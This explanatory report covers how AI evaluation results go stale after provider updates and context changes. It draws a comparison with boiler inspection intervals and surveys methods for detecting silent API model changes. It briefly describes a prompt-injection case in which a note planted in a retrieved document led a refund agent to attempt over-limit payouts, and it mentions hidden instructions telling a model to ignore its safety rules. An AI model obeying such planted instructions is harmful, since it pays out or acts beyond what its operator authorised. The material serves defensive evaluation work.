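# How long an AI test result stays valid after model updates and context changes

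## What exactly does an AI test result describe?

An AI test result records how one AI system behaved on one set of inputs at one time. Developers, regulators and outside auditors run such tests to learn how often a system gives dangerous advice, leaks private data, treats applicants unequally or acts without permission. Other people then rely on the result, often for a long time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives the example of New York City, which requires employers to commission a bias audit of automated hiring tools and accepts the result as evidence for up to a year. Boiler inspection works in roughly the same way, but a boiler changes little in a year, whereas an AI system may be updated during that time.

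An AI product may change after it is tested. Many AI products now run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes text in reply to text. The company behind the product often rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and sends requests to an endpoint, the address where the provider serves one model to paying users. The provider can change the model, the company can change what it has built around the model, and customers can change what they ask. Facchini, who ran the same bias audit of rented models three times over 13 months, calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object".

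### The parts of a configuration

Take an invented retailer with a customer-service agent on its website. (An agent is a language model that can act through other software as well as write replies.) The agent answers questions about deliveries and returns, and it can pay refunds of up to $200 without asking a member of staff. Seven things shape how it behaves, and together they make up its configuration:

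- The model version is the trained network itself. Providers sell it under two kinds of name. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version, and an alias is a name that the provider can point to a new version.
- The serving software runs the network on the provider's machines. It determines, among other things, the numerical precision of the calculations and the route a request takes.
- The settings travel with each request. They include how much randomness the model uses and how much reasoning it does before it answers.
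- The system prompt holds the standing instructions that the retailer gives the model before any customer speaks. Here it contains the refund policy and the $200 limit.
- The tools are programs the model can call. This agent has a refund tool, which takes an order number and an amount and pays the money.
- The retrieval sources are document stores or search services that feed text to the model when it answers. This agent has one, the retailer's help-centre articles.
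- The filters are separate checks on what goes in and what comes out. The retailer runs one that holds suspicious refunds for a member of staff, and the provider may run others.

The operating conditions are who uses the agent, for what, with what inputs and in what environment. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether the evidence about an AI system justifies deploying it, counts these conditions as part of the system. Keeping them separate is practical because the retailer can leave its system prompt unchanged but can't stop its customers from changing.

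A model's test score can't simply be reused for every product that runs on it, because the model interacts with the other parts of the product. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold, meaning the prompts and software around a model, raised one model's score to the top of a scale and left another's unchanged. Results also depend on the people using the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 points above doctors with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the same control group. A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring, but the doctor and the model assessed each case separately before the model wrote a synthesis. Accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with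 75% with conventional resources.

The retailer will also struggle to record its own configuration, because a snapshot doesn't fix every part of the system. Facchini read the public documents of six firms that serve models and found that four offer fixed versions. Anthropic made the firmest promise that a fixed version stays the same, but that promise didn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring business AI systems, requires evaluators to record the serving route, the numerical precision and the observed limits on input and output. It also notes that no evaluator controls all three for a closed model, one whose provider keeps the trained network to itself. So only the provider can complete the "serving software" part of the retailer's record.

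### A result as a claim with five parts

Suppose the retailer tests the agent on 2 March. Written out in full, the result is a claim with five parts:

1. Configuration: this snapshot, this system prompt, this refund tool, and so on through the list.
2. Inputs: 60 scripted conversations in which a customer presses for a refund above $200.
3. Scoring rule: a conversation counts as a failure if the tool pays out more than $200.
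4. Date: 2 March.
5. Failure rate, with its uncertainty: no failures in 60, so the true rate is probably below 6%.

The 6% comes from the chance of 60 clean runs, which is (1 − p)^60 if the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent. At p = 0.06 that chance is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the upper end of a 95% interval. The true rate could easily be lower, since an agent that fails 3% of the time would still produce 60 clean runs about one time in six. Establishing a much lower limit takes far more testing. Using a slightly more lenient one-sided bound, Srivastava calculates that 29 clean runs put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%.

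All of these figures apply to actual use only if the test inputs resemble those the agent will receive there. Sixty scripts written by one tester don't represent the public very well.

The scoring rule matters just as much. Srivastava describes an invented refund agent, similar to the retailer's, that made an over-limit tool call in 3 of 20 attempts because of a note planted in a retrieved document. After an authorisation check was added outside the model, the attack still reached the tool, but none of 60 forced attempts ended in a payment. The repaired agent would fail a test that counts tool calls but pass one that counts completed payments. A tester who reads only the final replies could miss the problem, since the reply can look fine either way.

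With the claim laid out like this, it becomes possible to say what a later event does to it.

| Later event | Part of the claim that no longer holds |
|---|---|
| The provider points an alias to a new model version | Configuration |
| The provider alters the serving software beneath a fixed snapshot | Configuration, perhaps without the retailer's knowledge |
| The retailer adds a holiday-returns article to the help centre | Configuration |
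| The refund tool gains a store-credit option | Configuration, and the scoring rule if it counted only cash |
| The retailer lowers the refund limit to $100 | Configuration and scoring rule |
| The retailer opens a Spanish-language site | Inputs |
| Customers share a new trick for extracting refunds | Inputs |
| The tester finds that the script logged failed runs as passes | Failure rate |

The date is the one part that no event can alter. Its job is to let a reader work out which events came afterwards.

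### Three ways a result goes out of date

A test result can go stale, most obviously because the system changes. Somebody may edit the prompt or replace the model, or a component may change without any decision by the retailer. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) gives two examples of such changes: a tool's interface silently changes its meaning, and an agent's memory fills with stale assumptions. The claim made at release can then go stale "without the system ever failing a release-time test".

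How a system is used can also change while its configuration stays the same. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, had a model that suggested replacements for out-of-stock products. In March 2020, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% because the pandemic had changed what people bought.

What testers and attackers know can also change. Once test questions circulate, a later model may have seen them in training, and its score then partly measures memory. For this reason, Gilda and Gilda (2026), drawing on earlier work, put the useful life of a fixed test set at six to twelve months in *Position*. Testers also discover their own mistakes. Gilda and Gilda found that a mismatch between two programs in their test software had recorded every script failure as a success. Such results were wrong from the start, but the testers learned this only later. Attackers learn as well, which is why Srivastava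 limits any misuse result to the version tested and the effort the testers put in.

The Instacart case comes from *AI Impermanence*, by Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025). They held 25 interviews with 26 experts between August and November 2022: 14 technical specialists from industry, eight researchers and four assessors. From the transcripts they identified three kinds of change. Change by accident is change nobody intends, such as a hidden flaw in the data, new hardware or a shift in the outside world. Change by update happens when someone retrains or extends the system. Change by design happens when the system keeps learning during use. In *New Paper Accepted*, a summary of the work, co-author Bena labels these "unintended", "occasional" and "certain", respectively.

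This sorts changes by cause and intention, so its categories don't match the five parts of the claim. An accidental change, for example, might alter the retailer's configuration or its inputs. The interviews are still relevant to validity, because assessors often treat a result as valid until someone substantially alters the system, whereas the interviewees kept describing cases where the inputs had changed instead. One machine learning engineer could not think of "a single use case where the data basis would never change". Brecker and colleagues therefore advise against any fixed validity period, such as three years, that ignores the particular system. They also report that organisations often avoid retraining for fear of making things worse, but the assessment of an unchanged system still becomes outdated.

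Interviews are good evidence of what kinds of change practitioners encounter and how they reason about them, and by the end of this series the researchers were hearing no new kinds. Interviews can't establish how often each kind occurs, how much results change afterwards, or whether an assessment that an interviewee distrusted was wrong. The sample was mostly European and included only four assessors, and the interviews ended in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The study mostly covers models that an organisation trains and retrains for itself, and has little on providers that replace the model a customer pays to use.

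### An outdated result may still be true

If the provider replaces the retailer's model in June, the March result no longer supports any claim about the agent now on the website. That doesn't mean the agent has started overpaying refunds. The new model may well be better at keeping to the limit, but nobody will know until somebody tests it.

Gilda and Gilda describe expired evidence as "uncertain, not disproved". Srivastava likewise labels a claim "Refuted" when evidence shows a violation and "Unresolved" when the evidence is missing or inadequate. In Facchini's audit, models playing venture investors favoured founders from elite universities in all sixteen runs, across five providers and 13 months. The size of the preference changed, however, and in one successor model it shifted from how much to invest to whether to invest. An auditor would therefore have been wrong to discard the old finding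 as expired, but also wrong to keep quoting the old number for the models then in use.

If a claim about an agent is refuted, the agent needs repair, whereas an unresolved claim needs a new test and perhaps tighter limits on the agent in the meantime. Under Srivastava's rules, an unresolved claim blocks full deployment if the potential harm is severe or irreversible. This seems right, since not knowing whether the claim holds is a poor reason to risk such harm. The same reasoning protects vendors, because a failed test from March is weak grounds for condemning a system rebuilt in June.

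### What survives a change

Retesting everything after every change would be expensive and mostly unnecessary. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) offers a way to work out which results can be kept. The method relies on projectibility, which is whether a result from observed cases warrants a stated conclusion about unobserved ones. Projectibility can be judged only for a specific inference, such as from 60 tested conversations to conversations with next month's customers. Reynolds describes both the observed result and the conclusion with five fields (object, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period). Wherever the two descriptions differ, anyone drawing the conclusion needs evidence that the difference is harmless.

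In a constructed example, a law firm accepts defects in at most 3% of the memos that an AI assistant drafts and a lawyer reviews. The claim is that the assistant meets this limit. On one type of request, 1 memo in 200 is defective and the upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the claim stands. When irrelevant cases are planted in the search results, 2 memos in 200 are defective and the upper bound rises to 3.11%, which is over the limit, so the claim is unresolved. On another type of request, 18 memos in 200 are defective and even the lower bound, 5.90%, is over the limit, so the claim is defeated. There are no observations for any later version of the model, so the claim is unresolved for those versions, however good the earlier results were.

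On this account, an update calls for new evidence only about the steps it affects. Task definitions, rules for selecting cases, reference answers and scoring procedures can often carry over, along with evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. Claims about what the model produces need new evidence once the model has materially changed. When its model changes in June, the retailer can keep its 60 conversations and its scoring rule, but it has to run the conversations again. If it instead opens a Spanish site and doesn't change the agent for English speakers, the March result still covers the English conversations, and the retailer needs new Spanish ones. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes accuracy figures, rankings and refusal behaviour, which are often highly sensitive to a new release, from findings about people and institutions, which may stay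 informative for longer.

A test result for an unchanged component can still become invalid when another component changes. Suppose the retailer's filter caught 90% of the old model's improper refunds, and the provider reports that the new model makes fewer errors. Combining these figures into a new, lower failure rate requires P(slips through | error, model), the probability that an error gets past the filter given which model made it. The old test measured only P(slips through | error), using the old model's errors. The two probabilities are equal only if an error's chance of slipping through doesn't depend on which model made it. If the new model's errors are rarer but more plausible, the filter would probably miss a larger share of them. Reynolds makes this argument using the example of lawyers reviewing drafts.

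The method is untested in practice, and Reynolds admits that an evaluator could narrow a failing claim until it passes. The method also depends on knowing what changed, so where a provider won't let a customer freeze the model and won't disclose enough about its updates, Reynolds would allow only a narrower or conditional authorisation.

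## Why could a boiler certificate last a year?

A boiler certificate could last a year because the metal usually weakens slowly and an inspector can find the damage before it becomes dangerous. The rules also covered much more than the date of the next inspection.

### How boilers wear out

A boiler explodes when the steam pressure exceeds what its metal can hold. Edward Marten, chief engineer of a British boiler insurer, collected records of 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), he could assign a cause to 649 of the explosions, and he warned that many of these causes were probably wrong. Worn-out or corroded boilers accounted for 145, and excess pressure, often from a safety valve that somebody had wedged or overloaded, for another 137. Most of the rest involved faulty construction, collapsed internal tubes, or plates that overheated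 because water wasn't reaching them. Marten thought sudden surges of pressure seldom caused explosions. Far more often, he wrote, the boiler had weakened until it could no longer hold its ordinary working pressure.

Corrosion thins the boiler's plates. Impure water pits them on the inside, while moisture from leaking joints and damp brickwork corrodes the outside. Metal that flexes with every change of pressure also develops deep, narrow furrows, much as a strip of iron weakens when bent back and forth. Scale, the mineral crust that water leaves behind, keeps water off the plate, so the fire overheats the metal, which softens, sags and may burn through.

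Marten's cases give some idea of how long all this took:

| Case | Cause | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two boilers that exploded at Aberaman, 1864 | Corrosive water from iron mines | About 8 years |
| Boilers under brick arches, tops dangerously thin | Leaking joints and trapped steam | About 7 years |
| Boilers covered with ashes, tops dangerously thin | Rain, leaks and corrosive ash | Under 2 years |
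| Boiler at Sheffield, 1865, plate down to 1/8 inch (3 mm) | Leaks after a poor repair | About 18 months |
| Boiler at Dudley, 1864, plate down from 1/2 inch to 1/16 inch (13 mm to 1.6 mm) | Scale | 6 weeks without cleaning |

A yearly inspection would have taken place at least once during the Sheffield case and several times during the Aberaman one. It could easily have missed the Dudley case, in which the boiler needed regular cleaning.

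Marten's own examples only partly support his claim that corrosion was "easily detected by moderate vigilance". Brickwork and ashes hid some of the worst damage. At Aberaman, people had watched the corrosion for years and thought it harmless. So an inspector had to reach the metal and judge how much of it was left.

### What Hartford's inspectors found

In the United States, boilers exploded almost once every four days during the 1850s, according to HSB's company history, *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. A group of businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, argued that better design and periodic inspection would prevent explosions. In 1866 members of the group founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold inspection and insurance together. The insurance gave owners a reason to accept inspection and the company a reason to inspect properly.

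Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869) includes one of the company's monthly reports. In February 1869 the company's inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. They condemned four boilers as beyond repair. When an inspector tapped the plates of one boiler with a hammer to check whether they were sound, the hammer went straight through.

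Some states and cities already required yearly inspections. But the company complained that their laws called only for a hydraulic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure to see whether it holds. A corroded boiler can pass this test, and Hartford's inspectors had found many badly weakened plates in places that enforced the yearly rule. The company sold a rival service, so it had an interest in finding fault with the official one. Its objection is still sound, because a yearly visit is of little use if the inspector doesn't look for the kind of damage that builds up between visits.

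Boilers continued to explode. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) reports that Hartford counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States the previous year. The count includes both inspected and uninspected boilers, so it can't show how much inspection helped.

### Calculating how long a wall will last

Once an inspector can measure the thickness of a wall, they can calculate how long it will take to become too thin. The American Petroleum Institute (API) sets out the method in API 510, its *Pressure Vessel Inspection Code*. API wrote the code for pressure vessels in the hydrocarbon and chemical industries, such as tanks that hold process fluids, not for boilers in general.

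Inspectors measure the same marked spots on each visit, which gives them a rate of loss. If a wall was 13 mm thick four years ago and is 12 mm thick now, it is losing 0.25 mm a year. The remaining life is then:

remaining life = (measured thickness − minimum thickness) / yearly loss

If the wall needs at least 9 mm to hold its pressure, the remaining life is (12 − 9) / 0.25, or 12 years.

The 2006 edition of the code limits the time between internal inspections to half the remaining life or 10 years, whichever is shorter, so this vessel, with 12 years left, needs an inspection within six. Halving the period protects against underestimating the corrosion rate. If corrosion doubled to 0.5 mm a year just after an inspection, the wall would lose 3 mm in six years and reach the 9 mm minimum when the next inspection fell due. The code applies the same allowance to the pressure a corroding vessel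 may carry, which is calculated from the measured thickness minus twice the expected loss.

An owner can exceed these limits with a formal assessment of how likely the vessel is to fail and how bad the consequences would be. When less than four years of life remain, the interval may equal the whole remaining life, up to two years. That seems an odd concession, since a vessel with 18 months left could then go 18 months without inspection, and any increase in corrosion would take it below the minimum. A later wording of the code, quoted in SAFTENG's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Frequencies*, keeps the half-life rule, the 10-year limit and this concession.

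The result's accuracy depends on the rate, which inspectors estimate from past losses. They compare the loss since the last visit with the loss over the vessel's life, and choose the figure that better reflects present conditions. If the owner changes the vessel's contents, maximum pressure or temperature range, the old interval lapses and the owner must set a new one. If nobody has a reliable rate for the new conditions, the code requires a measurement after about 1,000 hours of service (roughly six weeks).

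This formula helps explain why a year was usually safe for boilers, though the yearly rule doesn't come from it. The wall in the example would lose a twelfth of its spare thickness in a year, so corrosion would have to run 12 times as fast as measured to use it all up before the next inspection.

### What a boiler certificate permits

American states write their own boiler laws. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of chief inspectors, offers them a model law, NB-131, *Recommended Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Legislation* (2005). Under the model law, a power boiler, which makes steam at more than 15 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, needs a certificate inspection every year. The inspector examines the inside where the construction allows, and also examines the outside each year, with the boiler under pressure if possible. Low-pressure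 steam boilers for heating need a certificate inspection every two years, or every year in schools, hospitals and other public places.

A power boiler can go up to 36 months if operators attend it fully and its owner meets three further conditions:

- Trained people supervise continuous treatment of the water to limit corrosion and deposits.
- The owner keeps records of a daily water analysis and of every period out of service, with the reason.
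- The controls and safety devices are up to date, calibrated and working.

The daily analysis tracks a main cause of corrosion while nobody can see the metal.

 The board that administers the law may also grant longer intervals at its discretion.

The certificate states the inspection date and the boiler's maximum permitted pressure. Running the boiler above that pressure is a criminal offence, even if the certificate is only a week old. The owner has two months' grace after the due date, but a late inspection doesn't delay the next one. Officials can suspend the certificate at any time if they show that the boiler is dangerous or violates the rules, and the suspension lasts until the owner fixes the problem.

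States differ on how much extra time they allow for good maintenance. Connecticut General Statutes' *Section 29-237* (2019) allows 18 months, half the model law's maximum, for a power boiler with water treatment under a qualified engineer. Corrosion presumably works the same way in every state, so these intervals reflect official judgement as well as engineering.

The North Carolina Administrative Code allows certificates of up to three years, but requires much more evidence. The chief inspector must find that the longer interval is as safe as the normal one. Two state inspectors first do a baseline inspection of every accessible surface that holds pressure. Suspect areas go on a grid map with squares no more than four inches across, along with descriptions and photographs, so that the next inspector can find the same spots. The owner also supplies records of repairs, alterations and safety-valve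 tests. High-pressure boilers still need an external inspection six months after renewal and every year after that.

An earlier version of this policy, the North Carolina Department of Labor's *Extended Pressure Equipment Operating Certificates* (2010), called for remaining-life analyses of the boiler's headers, the large pipes that connect its tubes. The current rule calls for fitness-for-service reports instead.

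### Inspections outside the calendar

A repair or an accident can invalidate an inspection result the day after the inspection. The National Board's companion to the model law, *Recommended Administrative Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Rules and Regulations* (2005), defines an alteration as any change to the boiler's original description that affects its ability to contain pressure. Raising the permitted pressure counts, even without a physical change to the boiler. API 510 normally requires a pressure test after an alteration to a vessel it covers, and after a repair if the inspector thinks one is necessary. A vessel that changes both owner and location needs a full inspection before anyone uses it again.

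Accidents such as dry firing (heating a boiler without enough water in it) can also ruin the plates at any time of year. The National Board's rules cover such events in general terms. The owner must report an accident promptly, and an inspector who believes that a boiler endangers the public can demand an internal inspection, a pressure test or both. If the inspector finds the boiler unsafe, it must stay out of use until the owner has corrected the fault, and a new inspection must confirm the repair before a certificate is issued.

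None of this helps if nobody carries out the inspections. In April 2017, a steel tank in the steam system of the Loy-Lange Box Company in St. Louis exploded, killing an employee and three people in a nearby business. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022) traces the failure to corrosion that the company had known about since 2004. The city was responsible for inspecting such vessels but had never inspected this one. In 2012, a contractor replaced part of the corroded base but left a ring of the old steel in place, probably thinner than the required minimum. The agency that inspected the repair did not notice the problem, and the ring gave way five years later.

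### Does a rented AI model meet the same conditions?

Boiler damage was usually slow compared with the interval between inspections. A fixed AI model doesn't wear, because its trained network stays the same however many customers use it. But a provider can point an alias to a new model in a moment, with no gradual change for an inspector to catch. The retailer with the refund agent could test it on 2 March and be running a different model on 3 March. A rented model therefore fails the condition that change be slow between inspections, and choosing a snapshot only partly helps.

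Boiler damage was also visible to an inspector who knew where to look and could climb inside to measure the plates. The retailer can't examine the provider's machines and has to judge the model by what it does, which is rather like relying on the hydraulic test that Hartford criticised. The condition is at best partly met for the agent, because repeated tests can reveal a change in its behaviour only after it has happened, and only in the situations that the tester thought to try.

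The safety margin is even harder to convert into a validity period. Suppose the retailer can tolerate overpayments in 10% of the conversations where a customer presses for too much. Its test found that the true rate is probably below 6%, which leaves a margin of at least four percentage points. A boiler inspector would divide the wall's margin by its yearly loss to estimate how long it will last. The retailer has no such rate, because the next update might use up the whole margin, leave it unchanged or increase it. Calculating a validity period for an AI test therefore requires some substitute for that rate.

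The retailer comes closest to the boiler owner on operating limits. A boiler has a maximum pressure and a safety valve to enforce it. The retailer can place a check outside the model that blocks any refund above $200, as in Srivastava's example, and the check will keep working when the model changes. Like a safety valve, the check itself needs testing. It also limits only payments, so customers can still type whatever they like, and the agent can still give them wrong advice about their rights. A rented model can therefore meet this condition for only some of its actions.

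Finally, a boiler's owner decides when to patch a plate or raise the pressure, so the law can reasonably require the owner to report such changes. The retailer has the same control over its system prompt, its refund tool and its help-centre articles. But the retailer can't report a model change that the provider hasn't disclosed. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines is in a much better position, because no provider can replace that model without the company's knowledge.

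## How often do deployed models change without notice, and can an outsider tell?

The best available count suggests that a rented model changes about once every 14 months on average, though some providers change their models far more often than others. An outsider can detect many of these changes for a few dollars a year or less. It is much harder to find out what changed or whether it matters for safety.

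### Thirty-seven suspected changes

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the same tiny request every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers, over more than four months. They didn't track every endpoint for the whole period, so the total was 42.8 years of tracking across all endpoints. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

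| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

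Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download. A provider can change the serving software or hardware even when it runs the same published network, so these models may be less stable than a customer might expect.

The rates for single providers are rough. If changes happened independently, Fireworks' nine changes would be consistent with a true rate of about one to four a year, and OpenAI's zero with a rate of up to about 0.4. Changes probably aren't independent, because one software upgrade can affect several endpoints at once. Two of the 37 changes were on free endpoints whose paid versions changed too, so there were fewer than 37 separate decisions. The sample has no endpoints from Anthropic or Google, so the average is weak evidence about how often theirs change.

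Nobody has confirmed what the 37 changes were. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 may have been trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the listed words changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because someone had altered how the software turns the model's output into text.

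### How log-probability tracking works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities along with the reply. These log probabilities reveal much more than the text does. For example, if the probability of the most likely first word falls from 70% to 60%, the model will usually still write that word, but the log probability will show the drop.

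Log probabilities also fluctuate when nobody has changed anything. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation, as does the machine it runs on. A single comparison therefore proves nothing, so the researchers compare averages:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.
2. Record the log probabilities that the endpoint returns, usually for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
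3. Repeat this to build up two equal sets of replies, one from each period.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from a reply's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the missing value can't be higher.
5. For each token, take the size of the difference between its two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
6. Mix all the replies together, split them at random into two equal groups and recalculate S. Do this many times. The share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

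Suppose three tokens average −0.4, −1.5 and −2.6 in the first period and −0.9, −1.1 and −2.3 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so S is 0.4. If only 3 random splits in 1,000 produce an S of 0.4 or more, the p-value is 0.003, so chance is a poor explanation for the change.

The last step is a permutation test. Chauvin and colleagues had to check the live endpoints thousands of times, so for those they replaced the test with a stricter rule. They compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the next 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. That is a large shift, so the count of 37 probably leaves out many smaller changes.

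### Accuracy and cost

To measure accuracy on models they knew had changed, the researchers took five small open-weight models and made 58 altered versions of each by training them a little further, deleting some of their internal weights or adding random noise. They then compared log-probability tracking with two other methods. Model equality testing, an earlier approach by Irena Gao and colleagues, compares the text of many replies. The other gives the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and checks whether its accuracy on each one has changed.

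| Method | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The accuracy score is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher "change" reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The margins of error for tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so tracking may not be more accurate overall, but it is clearly better at finding small changes. When the researchers deleted weights, tracking reliably detected the change with as few as about one weight in 1,000 removed, compared with one in 16 for the algebra questions and one in two for model equality testing. Tracking could also detect a single step of further training. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a lighter kind of training that changes the weights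 much less. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than many commercial models have.

People give up on expensive monitoring. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran a standard set of test questions on five models four times a day. It ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

The main weakness of log-probability tracking is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, returned them. Anthropic offered none in March 2025, according to the survey of providers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). A provider can also make tracking harder later. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token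 requests there, but it did not set this minimum on its own endpoint.

A provider could also learn to recognise the prompt "x" sent every hour and answer it with an old copy of the model. Chauvin and colleagues think that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That is plausible for a large company but much less so for an anonymous reseller.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

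When an endpoint doesn't return log probabilities, an outsider can only examine its text output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to learn more from that text with border inputs, which are prompts where two next tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the answer settles on one of the two tokens.

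The method depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. If the top token's raw score is d higher than the runner-up's, and no other token is close, the model picks the top token with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. On an ordinary prompt d might be 1. At a temperature of 0.001, the model then picks the top token practically every time, and still does if an update moves d to 1.01. On a border input d is 0, so each token appears half the time. If the same update moves d to 0.01, the first token now appears 99.995% of the time, and a few replies are enough to reveal the change. At a temperature of 1, its share would rise only from 50% to 50.25%, which would take more than 100,000 replies to notice.

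Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this for small changes. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal available to the best possible test shrinks to zero if one token is clearly the most likely, but grows without limit for almost every kind of change if tokens are tied for most likely.

Border inputs are fairly common, even though exact ties should be extremely rare, because computers round their numbers and the usual fluctuations can push a near-tie either way. To find them, the researchers send random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep any that get more than one answer. They collect 50 replies to each border input as a reference, then later collect three more. A tied pair will give the same token three times in a row by chance a quarter of the time, so they average the results over five prompts.

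This method reached an accuracy score of 0.9 on altered open-weight models for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing scored 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

The researchers then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 76% after 2,000. The figure was 78% when they included models that would answer only after some reasoning. They couldn't test two endpoints because the provider hid the start of the model's output. They chose endpoints that cost no more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so these figures may not apply to the most expensive models.

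Earlier daily monitoring of 53 endpoints found a lasting change in eight of them over 23 days. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the first study, but 23 days is too short to establish a rate, and the first study covered different endpoints.

One of the eight changes has outside confirmation. The provider Together AI recorded in its public changelog that on 29 January it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more changes, to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may reflect a similar swap, since Together had redirected requests for that model to a newer one on 23 January.

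Border inputs found for one model are at most slightly useful for another, so a monitor may have to search for new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that uses the same natural-language prompts for every endpoint. The method adds up evidence over time and lets the user stop and check the result at any point.

### What an alarm leaves open

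Suppose the retailer with the refund agent monitors its endpoint and gets an alarm in June. It can't tell from log probabilities or border inputs what happened, because a software upgrade on the provider's machines and a completely new model can both set off the alarm. It also can't tell whether the agent has become more likely to overpay refunds, since a large shift in the first token after "x" may have no effect on safety and a small one may matter a great deal. Chauvin and colleagues propose their methods as a cheap first check that prompts a fuller investigation, which seems the right use for them.

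The lack of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing has changed, either. Both methods check only the first token or word of a reply, so they can miss a change that appears later, such as a limit on length. If the retailer sends test requests straight to the endpoint, those requests also bypass its own system prompt, tools and help-centre articles, so they won't detect changes to those.

### Is it the advertised model at all?

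Some customers also need to know whether they are getting the model they pay for. A provider can save money by quietly sending requests to a smaller model, or to a quantized copy, which stores the network's numbers less precisely. To detect this, an auditor needs a trusted copy of the advertised model, because comparing this month's replies with last month's won't reveal a substitution that began before the customer started using the service. Most of these tests therefore work only for open-weight models.

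In model equality testing, the auditor collects several replies to the same prompts from the endpoint and from the trusted copy. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The auditor then calculates:

difference = similarity within the endpoint's replies + similarity within the copy's replies − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Each term is an average over pairs of replies. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. A permutation test, like the one for log probabilities, shows whether the result is too large to be due to chance.

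Cai and colleagues tried this test against a provider that wants to avoid detection. With smaller models, it detected a quantized copy less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger models, but not when the provider mixed replies from the original and the quantized copy. When a fifth of the replies came from the quantized copy, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. Standard benchmarks weren't much help, as one version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% when quantized. Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, because a provider can use a system prompt to tell it what to answer.

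An audit works better if the provider can't recognise it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses ordinary user questions, each sent to the endpoint once. For each question, the auditor also generates 100 replies from a trusted copy of the model, scores all the replies by how predictable their words are to that copy, and ranks the endpoint's reply among them. If the endpoint runs the same model, its ranks across all the questions spread evenly from bottom to top. The test reliably detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules, but it almost never detected the 8-bit quantized copies of two of the three models tested.

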